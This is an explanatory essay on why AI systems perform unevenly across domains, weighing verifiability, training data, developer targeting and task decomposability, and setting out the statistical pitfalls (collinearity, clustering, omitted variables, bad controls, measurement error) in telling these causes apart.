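# Disentangling correlated predictors of AI task performance

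## Four explanations that fit coding equally well

General-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge collections of text and then produce prose, computer code or actions on a computer. Researchers call these systems' abilities "jagged" because they match human experts at some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy. Software and mathematics are among their strongest areas. There are several explanations for this, but it is hard to choose among them because software has every feature they are based on.

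An early use of the word "jagged" comes from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants. AI substantially improved the consultants' results on some realistic tasks and worsened them on others that looked similar, according to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). Wider surveys find the same unevenness. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), current systems can solve exam-style mathematics and science problems and complete narrow, well-defined programming tasks, but they cannot do useful housework as robots or perform equally well in languages with little presence online. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Stanford figures showing that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

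METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, expresses the gap in time horizons. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the system completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, contest mathematics and science questions, and horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen and web pages. These mid-2025 levels are long out of date, but the shorter horizons were growing about as fast as the longer ones, so screen control stayed roughly two years behind.

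The gap also appears within single models. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on stage in Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026) that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 could restructure a 100,000-line program, but told him to walk when he asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away.

### How a model learns

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they feed it billions or trillions of examples, many of them text from the internet. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns probabilities to the next word or word fragment. An algorithm then compares this prediction with what the human author wrote and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the right continuation slightly more probable. This process takes weeks or months. The model learns to imitate the text, and nobody has to judge whether a passage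 is correct. If few people have written about a subject, the algorithm has few chances to correct the model on it.

The second stage is post-training, and the form most relevant here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The developer sets a problem, and the model makes many attempts at it. An automatic check marks each attempt, for instance by comparing the final number with an answer key or running the code against a set of tests. Attempts that pass earn a reward, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make similar attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats. The developer has to supply problems and a check, but not worked solutions, and METR (2026) points out that anything a computer can grade can serve as a training environment of this sort. Because RLVR has nothing to reward if every attempt fails, it depends on pretraining to make the model good enough to succeed occasionally.

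### The four candidates

Verifiability is how easily, quickly and reliably a person or a program can judge whether a proposed answer is right. It would raise performance by making possible the rewards that RLVR needs. In *Verifiability* (November 2025), Karpathy describes this as the ability to practise, which requires that the model can start a fresh attempt, that it can make a great many attempts, and that an automatic process can reward each one. He argues that when these conditions aren't met, a skill has to come from weaker means such as imitation, or from luck in how the model generalises.

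Data abundance is the amount of relevant human-written material in a model's training data. It improves performance through pretraining, which doesn't require a way to check the model's answers. For example, a model trained on ten thousand explanations of a tax rule has its predictions corrected on each one.

A third explanation is developer targeting, which is companies' deliberate effort to improve a domain through data, training tasks or evaluation. Companies tend to target domains where customers pay. Karpathy said in the Sequoia Capital conversation that labs probably left out many verifiable environments because the resulting skill would not be very useful. Targeting works largely through the other factors. A company that decides to improve tax accounting will buy tax documents and develop ways to check tax returns, so the same improvement can reflect both targeting and available data.

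Decomposability is how far a task splits into short steps that a system can do, and correct, one at a time. It could matter because errors compound over long tasks. If a job takes 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, and a single error ruins the whole, the chance of finishing is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If the system notices every failed step and can retry it once with the same odds, the chance that a step fails for good drops to 1 in 10,000, and the chance of finishing rises to about 99%, even though the individual steps are no easier. Size alone does not make a task decomposable in an interesting way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The relevant cases are projects whose parts belong together but which a worker can still advance piece by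 piece.

All four explanations fit coding well. Programs run or crash, and tests pass or fail. Programmers have published enormous amounts of code, along with discussion of what went wrong with it. Coding assistants sell. Programmers usually write a program one function at a time and can fix each function before starting the next. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research, gave several of these explanations together when he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ryan Greenblatt*, why AI is especially good at AI research and development, much of which is programming. He said that the companies try very hard at it, that it is fairly verifiable, and that one can work iteratively. He may well be right about all three, but we can't tell from his answer how good the systems would be if one were missing.

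### Verifier's law

The clearest case for a single candidate dates from July 2025, when the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, set out from the fact that some problems are much easier to check than to solve. A sudoku takes many trials to fill in and almost no time to check. Other tasks go the opposite way: fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence that would take years to test. What Wei calls verifier's law holds that "the ease of training AI to solve a task" rises in proportion to the task's verifiability. He adds a forecast, that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five conditions:

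1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions to one problem by merit, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also remarks that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. This weakens the argument, because if hard-to-verify benchmarks barely exist, nobody can compare AI's record on them with its record on easy-to-verify ones.

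His essay also shows that people can make tasks easier to verify. An answer key makes a laborious competition problem trivial to check, and a good set of tests does the same for code. The people who write those keys and tests often already want AI to improve in that domain, so a high verifiability score may partly reflect earlier targeting.

The law concerns how easy it is to train AI on a task, not how well AI does the task today. Suppose a model plays an obscure board game badly, although a program could referee it perfectly. This doesn't contradict the law, because developers may not have bothered to train on the game. Nor does a model that chats fluently in a domain with no usable check, because the law doesn't cover what imitation can achieve. To get from the law to a claim about present performance, one needs a further premise, that developers do train on what is easy to verify. Wei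 makes a claim about performance when he expects AI to be "much smarter at verifiable tasks", and Karpathy makes a stronger one when he calls verifiability the most predictive feature of a task. By the spring of 2026, Karpathy had amended his claim and thought the pattern was some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care".

### Checks in training and checks at work

A task can be "easy to verify" in two ways. A training-time check lets the developer test answers to reward or select a model during training. A run-time check lets the AI system test its own work while doing the task. Software often has both, since the tests used to reward a model in training resemble the tests it can run on a customer's program.

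Answers in competition mathematics can be checked mainly during training. Kim's blog essay on verifiability contrasts a coding task that includes its own tests with a competition problem whose answer only someone with the key can confirm. The developer has the key during training, but the model doesn't have it when it takes the exam. The reverse also occurs, since a company's private software may include thorough tests that no AI developer has seen but that a model working on the software can run.

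The distinction matters because training-time checks change the model, while run-time checks leave the weights alone and let the system find its mistakes and try again, as the 100-step example assumed. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE stands for software engineering), Greenblatt admits that he had not properly accounted for checks helping in both ways. He ranks tasks in three tiers: software tasks that the AI can easily check for itself, tasks that a developer can readily check but the AI cannot, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. The drop in performance from the top tier to the middle one looks to him much larger than the drop from the middle to the bottom, an impression based on his own trials and on demonstrations he had seen. If it holds up, much of the apparent effect of RLVR is due to run-time checking or to decomposability,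 because the top-tier tasks that go best are also those a system can improve bit by bit. Greenblatt notes that some software is much harder to build incrementally, including systems with many processes running at once and programs that rely on difficult algorithms.

### Eight domains compared

The scores below are illustrative guesses about general-purpose language models, and a reasonable person could score several of them one step higher or lower. "Formal proof" means mathematics written in a language so strict that a program can check every line. "Chess" means chess played by a language model, not by a dedicated chess engine.

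| Domain | Verifiability | Data abundance | Developer targeting | Decomposability | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | High | High | High | High | All high |
| Competition mathematics | High | High | High | High | All high |
| Formal proof | High | Low | Middle | High | Mixed |
| Chess | High | High | Low | Middle | Mixed |
| Rare-language translation | Middle | Low | Low | High | Mixed |
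| Fiction | Low | High | Low | Low | Mixed |
| Legal drafting | Low | Middle | Middle | Middle | Nothing high |
| Physical repair advice | Low | Middle | Low | Low | Nearly all low |

The top two and bottom two rows may be enough to predict performance. Someone who wants to guess how AI will do in a new domain can ask whether the domain resembles software or plumbing, and the guess will often be good whichever column actually affects performance. Explaining performance is harder because it requires knowing what would happen if one column changed and the others stayed the same. A law firm needs to know this before it pays for better checks, more documents, or a new way of dividing up the drafting.

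A full explanation would also cover what happens inside the model. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) reports an experiment on an artificial task built from two layers, designed so that the researchers knew which intermediate quantities a right answer required. The network learned the first layer unevenly, which accounted for part of its failures on the whole task. Researchers rarely know these quantities for a large commercial model, so the coarser factors in the table are more practical to study.

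The factors may also combine. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026) gives a "rough formula" that multiplies verifiability, training attention, data coverage and economic value. A language model drafted the text from Karpathy's talk and writings, and he read it through before posting it, so the formula is a sketch at best. Multiplying the factors is a substantive assumption, because one very low factor then drags down the whole product, and AI performance should be disappointing in every mixed row. If the factors were added instead, a high score in one column could make up for a low one in another.

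Verifiability and data abundance lead to the most sharply different predictions for formal proof. If verifiability drives performance, models should do well at it despite having few formal proofs to imitate. If data abundance does, they should do clearly worse than in ordinary written mathematics. Decomposability leads to the same prediction as verifiability, since a proof splits into lemmas that the checker accepts one by one. If targeting drives performance, progress should depend on how much the laboratories choose to spend.

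Verifiability and data abundance both predict that models will be strong at chess, while targeting predicts that they will be weak. Decomposability predicts something in between, because a game divides neatly into moves but a player can't take back a bad one. Chess play improved a good deal from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and Karpathy attributes the gain to a large amount of chess data that someone at OpenAI decided to add to pretraining. This is hearsay he got from the internet. If it is true, verifiability did not cause the improvement, since chess was as easy to check before as after. The story can't be used to separate data abundance from targeting, because someone chose to add the data.

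Translation into and out of rare languages is easy to decompose, because a translator can go sentence by sentence, but training data is scarce and commercial interest is slight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that performance tends to decline in languages with less training data, so decomposability is evidently not enough for strong performance. The comparison can't show whether scarce data or slight commercial interest is responsible. Translation is moderately verifiable, so verifiability predicts a middling result, which is hard to distinguish from what either of those explanations predicts.

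Fiction best isolates the effect of data abundance, because that explanation predicts models will write it well and the other three predict they will write it poorly. It is also the row where the outcome is hardest to judge, because there is no agreed way to check how well a model writes. Karpathy places creative work among the tasks that lag. On Wei's account, the lack of an agreed check also makes fiction hard to train on.

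## Why a comparison of domains cannot settle the matter

An obvious way to choose among the four explanations is to score many domains on all four and run a regression, a calculation that finds the weighted sum of the predictors closest to the observed results. The equation would be:

success = a + b₁ × verifiability + b₂ × data abundance + b₃ × targeting + b₄ × decomposability + error

Success could be the percentage of a domain's tasks that a model completes. The intercept, a, is a baseline, and the error is everything about a domain that the four predictors do not capture. The slope b₁ is the difference in success between two domains that are one step apart in verifiability and equal on the other three predictors. For several reasons, b₁ is not a reliable estimate of the effect of verifiability, meaning the number of percentage points a domain would gain if someone made it one step easier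 to check. Some of these reasons make the slope imprecise, which more domains would help with, but others make it wrong however many domains there are.

### Predictors that move together

Every slope has a standard error, which measures how far the estimate would typically move if the errors had fallen differently. Correlation among the predictors, or collinearity, makes it larger. To see why, take each domain's verifiability score and subtract the part that the other three predictors can forecast. Call the remainder r. The regression can learn about verifiability separately from the other predictors only through r, and if y is a domain's success, the slope works out as:

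b₁ = Σ(r × y) / Σr²

Suppose the errors are independent and each has variance σ². The variance of b₁ is then σ² × Σr² / (Σr²)², which simplifies to σ² / Σr². Now let R² be the share of the variation in verifiability that the other predictors account for, and let x be a domain's distance from average verifiability. The remainder contains a share 1 − R² of the variation, so Σr² = (1 − R²) × Σx², and:

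variance of b₁ = σ² / [(1 − R²) × Σx²]

If verifiability were uncorrelated with the other predictors, R² would be zero and the variance would be σ² / Σx². Collinearity multiplies that variance by 1/(1 − R²), the variance inflation factor (VIF). With only two predictors, R² is the square of their correlation, so a correlation of 0.9 gives an R² of 0.81 and a VIF of 5.3. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it grows 2.3-fold. At a correlation of 0.95, the VIF is 10.3 and the standard error grows 3.2-fold.

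The eight domains scored earlier can serve as a test, with high scored as 3, middle as 2 and low as 1. Verifiability and decomposability then correlate at 0.85, and the other three predictors together account for 82% of the variation in verifiability, which gives it a variance inflation factor (VIF) of 5.7. Without chess and formal proof, which are unusual domains, the VIF rises to about 123, partly because four predictors have little room to differ across only six domains.

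Researchers often treat a VIF above 4 or 10 as a reason to distrust a result or drop a predictor. O'Brien (2007), in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*, shows that this can be a mistake. In one of his examples, a slope with a VIF of 20 is more precise than one with a VIF of 1.25, because the first regression has four times as many cases and explains 90% of the variance in the outcome instead of 40%. Precision depends on the whole variance formula, including the number of cases. O'Brien quotes the econometrician Arthur Goldberger, who suggested that textbooks neglect the problem of small samples and proposed calling it "micronumerosity". A low VIF does not guarantee a sound result either. *The VIF Score. What is it Good For?* (2025) finds no valid basis for using such thresholds to rule out false positives caused by collinearity.

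### Eight domains, however many tasks

Eight domains are very few for this regression, which estimates five numbers, an intercept and four slopes. That leaves three degrees of freedom, or independent pieces of information, for estimating the size of the errors. A slope therefore has to lie 3.2 standard errors from zero to pass the usual 5% significance test, compared with about 2 in a large sample. A good fit would also mean little, because four columns of random numbers would on average account for four-sevenths of the variation in success across eight domains.

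Analyzing the thousands of individual tasks in benchmarks does not solve the problem if the predictors vary only by domain. Every chess task then has the same verifiability score and shares whatever else is peculiar to chess. Five hundred chess tasks measure a model's success at chess very well, but they give only one example of a domain with the verifiability of chess.

Economists ran into this problem when they combined data on individual workers with data on their states. Moulton (1990), in *An Illustration of a Pitfall in Estimating the Effects of Aggregate Variables*, warned that ordinary standard errors can be far too small in such studies. Cheah (2009) recounts in *Clustering Standard Errors or Modeling Multilevel Data?* that Moulton added state figures with no plausible bearing on wages, such as newspaper circulation, along with a random number for each state. Some of these variables,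 including the random number, were statistically significant.

Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, give a formula for the size of the mistake. When groups are of roughly equal size, the ordinary estimate of a slope's variance is too small by a factor of about:

1 + ρₓ × ρᵤ × (m − 1)

Here m is the number of cases per group, ρᵤ is the correlation between the errors of two cases in the same group, and ρₓ is the correlation between their predictor values, which is 1 if the predictor never varies within a group. Moulton's data covered 18,946 workers in 49 states, about 387 per state, with an error correlation of only 0.032. The factor was 13.3, so the correct standard errors were 3.7 times the ordinary ones.

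Suppose a benchmark has eight domains with 500 tasks each, and errors within a domain correlate at 0.1. The factor is 50.9, so the correct standard errors are about seven times the ordinary ones. Ten times as many tasks would shrink the correct standard errors by less than 1%, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between domains. Cameron and Miller note that when groups are equal in size and no predictor varies within them, a regression on individual cases gives the same slopes as a regression on the group averages, so the 4,000 tasks amount to eight data points. They credit Donald and Lang (2007), in *Inference with Difference-in-Differences and Other Panel Data*, with the rule that the degrees of freedom equal the number of groups minus the number of group-level coefficients, which still gives three here.

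Statistical software can account for correlation within groups by using cluster-robust standard errors, but this correction relies on having many groups. Cameron and Miller say that fewer than 20 or fewer than 50 may be too few groups, depending on the data. In simulations they report, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate had a rate of 6.8% with 30 groups, 11.8% with 10 and 20.8% with 5. Unequal group sizes made the problem worse, which is a concern for any collection of AI benchmarks with far more software tasks than legal ones.

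Cheah repeated Moulton's exercise with 81,588 workers, drawing a random number for each state 1,000 times. Clustered standard errors produced a false finding about 25% of the time, compared with about 6% for a multilevel model, which gives each state its own random shift in wages. The 25% rate is much higher than we would expect from the simulations above for about 50 states, possibly because Cheah's regression also included 15 other state-level variables. The domain regression has even more predictors relative to its number of groups.

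A separate baseline for each domain would absorb everything peculiar to that domain. But all four predictors are constant within domains, so the baselines would absorb them too, and their slopes could not be estimated. Estimating the slopes requires predictors that vary among tasks within a domain, as they do in studies confined to software.

### Factors missing from the equation

With so few domains, an analyst might drop decomposability, which lowers the VIF and frees up a degree of freedom. But if decomposability affects success, verifiability now gets credit for it. The size of the error follows from the formula for omitted-variable bias:

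slope without the omitted factor = slope with it + (effect of the omitted factor × its average rise per step of the included one)

In the table of eight domains, a domain one step higher in verifiability is on average 0.85 steps higher in decomposability. Suppose each step of decomposability adds 20 percentage points to the success rate and verifiability adds nothing. A regression on verifiability alone would then give a slope of about 17 points per step, all of it due to decomposability.

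Collinearity produces a wide range of uncertainty, so readers can at least see that the estimate is imprecise. Omitting a factor is worse in this respect, because the regression can give a narrow range around the wrong number. Adding more domains narrows that range further without correcting the number.

Including all four candidates doesn't remove the danger, because other factors may also matter. Software tasks tend to have clear written instructions and require nothing outside the computer. Both features could help an AI system directly, and both probably correlate with easy checking. An omitted factor can also hide a real effect. If hard-to-check domains contained easier tasks, the estimated slope on verifiability would be too small.

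### Success as a cause

The regression treats success as the result of the other factors, but success probably influences them too. Once a model can write usable code, companies can sell the model, and the revenue gives them a reason to target coding further. They collect more programming data and build more tests, and their customers write tests too. A few years later, coding scores high on targeting, data abundance and verifiability partly because of that earlier success.

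The scoring can introduce the same problem. A person who rates domains today knows which ones AI does well in, and may rate coding as easy to check partly because automated coding has gone well. Older ratings, or ratings from people who don't know the results, would reduce this bias. They would not fully solve the underlying problem, because companies also invest where they expect success, and an early score on targeting may reflect that expectation.

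### Controls that hide an effect

The influences among the factors are easier to follow as a causal graph, with a point for each factor and an arrow for each direct influence. One arrow runs from verifiability to success, through checks during training and at run time. Another runs from verifiability to targeting, because companies prefer to work where they can measure progress, and a third runs from targeting to success. Arrows also run from decomposability to verifiability, because short steps are easier to check, and from decomposability to success. Targeting has an arrow to data abundance, because companies buy material for the domains they target, and one back to verifiability, because they write tests for those domains. The last arrow runs from success back to targeting.

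A control variable added to remove bias can create it instead. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) uses such graphs to show when this happens. One case is a variable on the path from cause to outcome, as targeting is here. Suppose that one more step of verifiability adds 10 points to success directly and also raises targeting by half a step, and that each step of targeting adds 20 points. The total effect of verifiability is then 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 points. A regression that includes targeting compares domains with equal targeting, so it estimates only the direct effect of 10 points. If verifiability worked entirely by raising targeting, the same regression would estimate zero, and a reader might wrongly conclude that building better checks is pointless.

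Even if the analyst wants only the direct effect of verifiability, the regression can get it wrong, because an unmeasured factor may influence both targeting and success. Suppose companies target two domains equally heavily, one easy to check and one hard. The hard one must have attracted the money for some other reason, perhaps that early models showed unusual promise in it. That promise also raises its later success. Hard-to-check domains then look better in the comparison than their poor checks would suggest, and the estimated slope on verifiability is too small.

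Leaving targeting out of the regression can also bias the result. If targeting affects verifiability, it is a common cause of verifiability and success, and the regression has to control for it. Causation between verifiability and targeting could plausibly run in either direction, so comparing domains at a single point in time cannot show whether to control for targeting.

Reading all four slopes as effects is a further problem. Hünermund and Louw (2020), in *On the Nuisance of Control Variables*, argue that even when a regression correctly estimates the effect of one factor, the coefficients on its control variables are unlikely to be effects themselves. Verifiability, for example, is a bad control when estimating the effect of decomposability, because part of that effect may run through easier checking. So a regression that sensibly controls for decomposability to estimate the effect of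 verifiability can't also be used to estimate the effect of decomposability.

### Tasks that never reach the data

All of this assumes that results exist for hard-to-check tasks. Such results are scarce because, as Wei noted, benchmarks that nobody can score quickly and objectively rarely catch on.

*FACET* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how thoroughly large-scale task generation can filter out tasks without a working automatic check. The method generates command-line jobs for AI agents and keeps a job only if its environment builds, its check fails at the start, a reference solution runs, and the check then passes. It discards any job that still fails after at most five repair attempts. All 6,078 jobs in the collection have a working check, so the collection can't show how agents do without one. These are training tasks, not a benchmark, but Terminal-Bench 2.1, the benchmark on which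 Shi and colleagues test the resulting models, also scores answers by running checks.

Less extreme filtering still reduces precision, because the spread of the predictor, Σx², is in the denominator of the variance formula. If the standard deviation of verifiability is a third as large among benchmark tasks as among the tasks people do at work, the standard error of its slope triples.

Filtering can also bias the slope. Legal drafting is hard to score, so a benchmark for law may consist of multiple-choice questions. An analyst who gives law a low verifiability score but measures success on those questions is pairing a feature of one task with the result of another. If models do well on the questions, they appear to do well on hard-to-check work, and the slope on verifiability shrinks towards zero.

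### Two stories behind one table

Using more domains, with little correlation between the predictors, would solve the precision problems. The made-up example below has 18 domains and two predictors, and shows the number of domains in which AI is strong.

| Verifiability | Developer targeting | Domains | Domains where AI is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 5 | 4 |
| High | Low | 4 | 2 |
| Low | High | 4 | 2 |
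| Low | Low | 5 | 1 |

In the first story, verifiability causes success. Nine of the domains are easy to check and nine are hard. AI becomes strong in six of the easy ones and three of the hard ones. Companies then see where AI is strong and target two-thirds of the strong domains and one-third of the weak ones, without regard to verifiability. Among the strong domains, they target four of the six that are easy to check and two of the three that are hard. Among the weak domains, they target one of the three that are easy to check and two of the six that are hard. These counts produce the table above, even though targeting had no effect on success.

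In the second story, targeting causes success. Companies target nine domains and neglect nine others, and AI becomes strong in six of the targeted domains and three of the neglected ones. People then build good checks for two-thirds of the strong domains, where AI is in use, and for one-third of the weak ones, regardless of which domains were targeted. This produces the same table, even though verifiability had no effect on success.

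In a regression on these 18 domains, high verifiability and high targeting each add 30 percentage points to the chance that AI is strong, and the fit to the four rows is exact. An analyst who concluded that both factors matter equally would be wrong in both stories. In the first, the true effects are 33 points for verifiability and zero for targeting, and in the second these effects are reversed. Econometricians call this a failure of identification, meaning that the data can't single out one causal effect, even with unlimited observations of the same kind. Here, 18,000 domains in the same proportions would give the same two slopes. Collinearity doesn't explain the problem, since the two predictors correlate at only 0.11 and the VIF is 1.01.

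The stories do differ on what would happen if someone built good checks for the nine hard-to-check domains before AI was any good at them. In the first story, AI would become strong in six of those domains instead of three, while in the second it would still become strong in only three. To tell the stories apart, a researcher needs to know which change came first or find a case in which one factor changed and the other didn't.

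## Measuring task features and AI success

Any study that tries to separate the four explanations needs to measure how well AI does on each task and how the task scores on each of the four predictors. A poor choice of either measure can create a false finding or hide a real one before the researcher runs a regression.

### Three ways to score the outcome

The simplest outcome is raw success, the share of a model's attempts at a task that succeed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 25% of its attempts at "small scaling law", a machine-learning research task, and that its successor, Opus 4.6, succeeded in 86%.

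Raw success rates tend to cluster at 0% and 100%. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) studied 45,769 software tasks that one coding model had attempted about five times each. The model solved 49.8% of the tasks every time and 32.5% never, so only 17.7% had mixed results. Five attempts can't distinguish an easy task from a very easy one, because a task that the model solves 87% of the time would still get a perfect score in about half of all sets of five attempts. A plot of the scores shows the clustering, and adding results from weaker and stronger models usually spreads the scores out.

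Raw success also mixes together everything that makes a task hard, including its length, so verifiability can get credit for length if the hard-to-check tasks are also the long ones. Residual difficulty removes the part of success that length predicts. If a skilled human needs time t for a task, METR models a system's chance of success as:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The residual is observed success minus predicted success, so a negative residual means the task is harder for AI than predicted from its human time. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, an essay on why AI performance is uneven, uses this residual averaged over four models.

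METR reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour for Opus 4.6, which correspond to a β of about 0.6. If the scaling-law task takes a skilled human eight hours, the predicted success rate would be σ(0.6 × (log 12 − log 8)) = σ(0.24), or 56%. Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% of the time, so the residual would be +30 percentage points.

That figure is only as good as the eight hours. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings lie within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When nobody has timed a task and a researcher estimates its length instead, the factor is four. An error of three in either direction would change the example as follows:

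| True human time | Predicted success | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours 40 minutes | 71% | +15 points |
| 8 hours | 56% | +30 points |
| 24 hours | 40% | +46 points |

The residual also depends on the shape of the curve. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to fit a few odd failures on very easy tasks. Failures on one-minute tasks can therefore change a model's residuals on day-long ones. The baseline is even less certain for the newest models, since METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

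Human time is another control that hides part of the effect of verifiability, even when it is measured accurately, because a good set of tests speeds up human programmers too. The remaining effect reflects only how much more easy checking helps AI than it helps people. That estimate is suitable for explaining why AI is strong at tasks that people find hard, but not for deciding whether better checks are worth building.

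Item response theory (IRT) needs no human times. It estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from a table of which models succeeded at which tasks. In the simplest version, which Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, apply to coding agents:

P(success) = σ(ability − difficulty)

A task's difficulty is thus the ability at which a model succeeds half the time. Suppose results on other tasks give Opus 4.5 an ability of 1.0 and Opus 4.6 an ability of 2.4. These numbers are invented, and the scale is arbitrary, since adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predicted success rates unchanged. If both models made the same number of attempts, the best-fitting difficulty for the scaling-law task is 1.45. The predicted success rates are 39% for Opus 4.5 and 72% for Opus 4.6, which add up to the same total as the observed 25% and 86%.

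IRT accounts for which models attempted each task, so a task doesn't look easy just because only strong models tried it. But in the example, its prediction is off by 14 points for each model, because the task separates the two more sharply than the formula allows. A two-parameter version, σ(a × (ability − difficulty)), gives each task its own sharpness, a. Neither version estimates difficulty well for a task that every model fails, because any sufficiently high value fits the results. Researchers usually drop such tasks, which adds to the filtering that already keeps hard-to-check work out of benchmarks.

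### How much of difficulty is length

IRT difficulty still includes whatever makes long tasks hard. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter version to results from several benchmarks, then compared the difficulty of 170 METR tasks with the time skilled humans needed. The logarithm of human time rose linearly with difficulty (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time.

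The line fit less well on Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, where the R² was 0.45, but 92.3% of the predicted times were still between half and double the recorded ones. Predictions from raw success were much too short, and two language models' estimates from task descriptions were too long.

With an R² of 0.81, task length leaves 19% of the variation unexplained, which has to cover the four candidate explanations, any other influences and errors in the human times. The unexplained share might be larger in a more uniform collection, because METR's tasks range from single computer actions to research projects, and a range that wide makes a high R² easier to reach.

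Liu and colleagues also use the line to estimate human times for benchmarks that lack them. Calculating residual difficulty from those estimates would be a mistake. If hard-to-check tasks are unusually hard for AI, the method assigns them longer human times, which removes the residual the researcher is looking for.

### What counts as a success

All three measures depend on whether an attempt passes or fails, and two reasonable checks can disagree about that. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared automatic tests with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The projects' developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR then reviewed 15 of the model's submissions by hand, including 4 that had passed the tests, and found none that the projects could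 accept unchanged. All four test-passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one got the core function wrong. METR roughly estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four.

The sample is small, and the two projects have unusually high standards, but the gap shows how an outcome measure can produce a false effect of verifiability. Suppose a study scores software with automatic tests and legal drafting by expert review. A model that is equally good at both will look much better at software, and the regression will attribute the difference to easier checking. Scoring some of the same software tasks both ways, as METR did, would show how much of the difference comes from the scoring method.

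METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) has since repeated the comparison with maintainers, who decide what code their projects accept. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, or proposed code changes, for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Their acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the automatic pass rate, or 24.2 points below after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. To make this adjustment, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR divided all the acceptance rates by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%.

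METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because each model had one attempt and could not respond to a reviewer. The newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap may well have changed. Researchers who use test results from any period still have to check whether the tests measure what readers will take "success" to mean.

### Scoring the predictors

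If maintainers turn down almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted, people who rate something as vague as decomposability will probably disagree as well. For this reason at least two people should score the same tasks separately. Simple percentage agreement is misleading when most tasks get the same label, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

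Suppose two raters each call 80% of tasks easy to check, and they agree on 84% of all tasks. If they had assigned these labels at random, they would still have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5, a much weaker result than 84% agreement suggests. Even a kappa of 1 would not prove the ratings right, because what the raters know about AI's successes may influence them both.

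A language model can rate thousands of tasks cheaply. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used GPT-5.4 to explore each task's computer environment and score about 25 features, nearly all yes or no. Several measure forms of verifiability: whether the AI system can find out its exact score, whether it can work out a good approximation, and whether it can tell that it has passed. These verifiability features all concern run-time checks, so they can't be used to test whether training-time checks matter.

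Other features in the list combine more than one of the four explanations. Whether a task resembles those that leading models trained on reflects both data abundance and developer targeting, and GPT-5.4 could only guess at it. Another feature, "can hill climb", requires a good approximate score, fine-grained scoring and little risk of having to abandon a half-finished approach. It combines verifiability with something close to decomposability, and no regression can separate the two once they are combined.

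Changing the model that rates tasks is a simple way to test how much a result depends on the rater. Ge and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 score coding tasks on features such as how easy a solution is to verify, and used the scores to help predict IRT difficulty. They measured accuracy as the chance that their method ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing would score 0.5. On GSO, a benchmark that tests making programs run faster, accuracy was 0.804 with ratings from Opus 4.6, 0.746 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.701 with GPT-5.4. On SWE-bench Verified, the three raters gave nearly identical accuracy.

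Ge and colleagues stress that their results are predictive, so a feature may indicate a task's difficulty without causing it. Their raters normally saw the reference solution along with the task. A model that has seen the solution might well rate a task as easy to verify because the solution looks easy.

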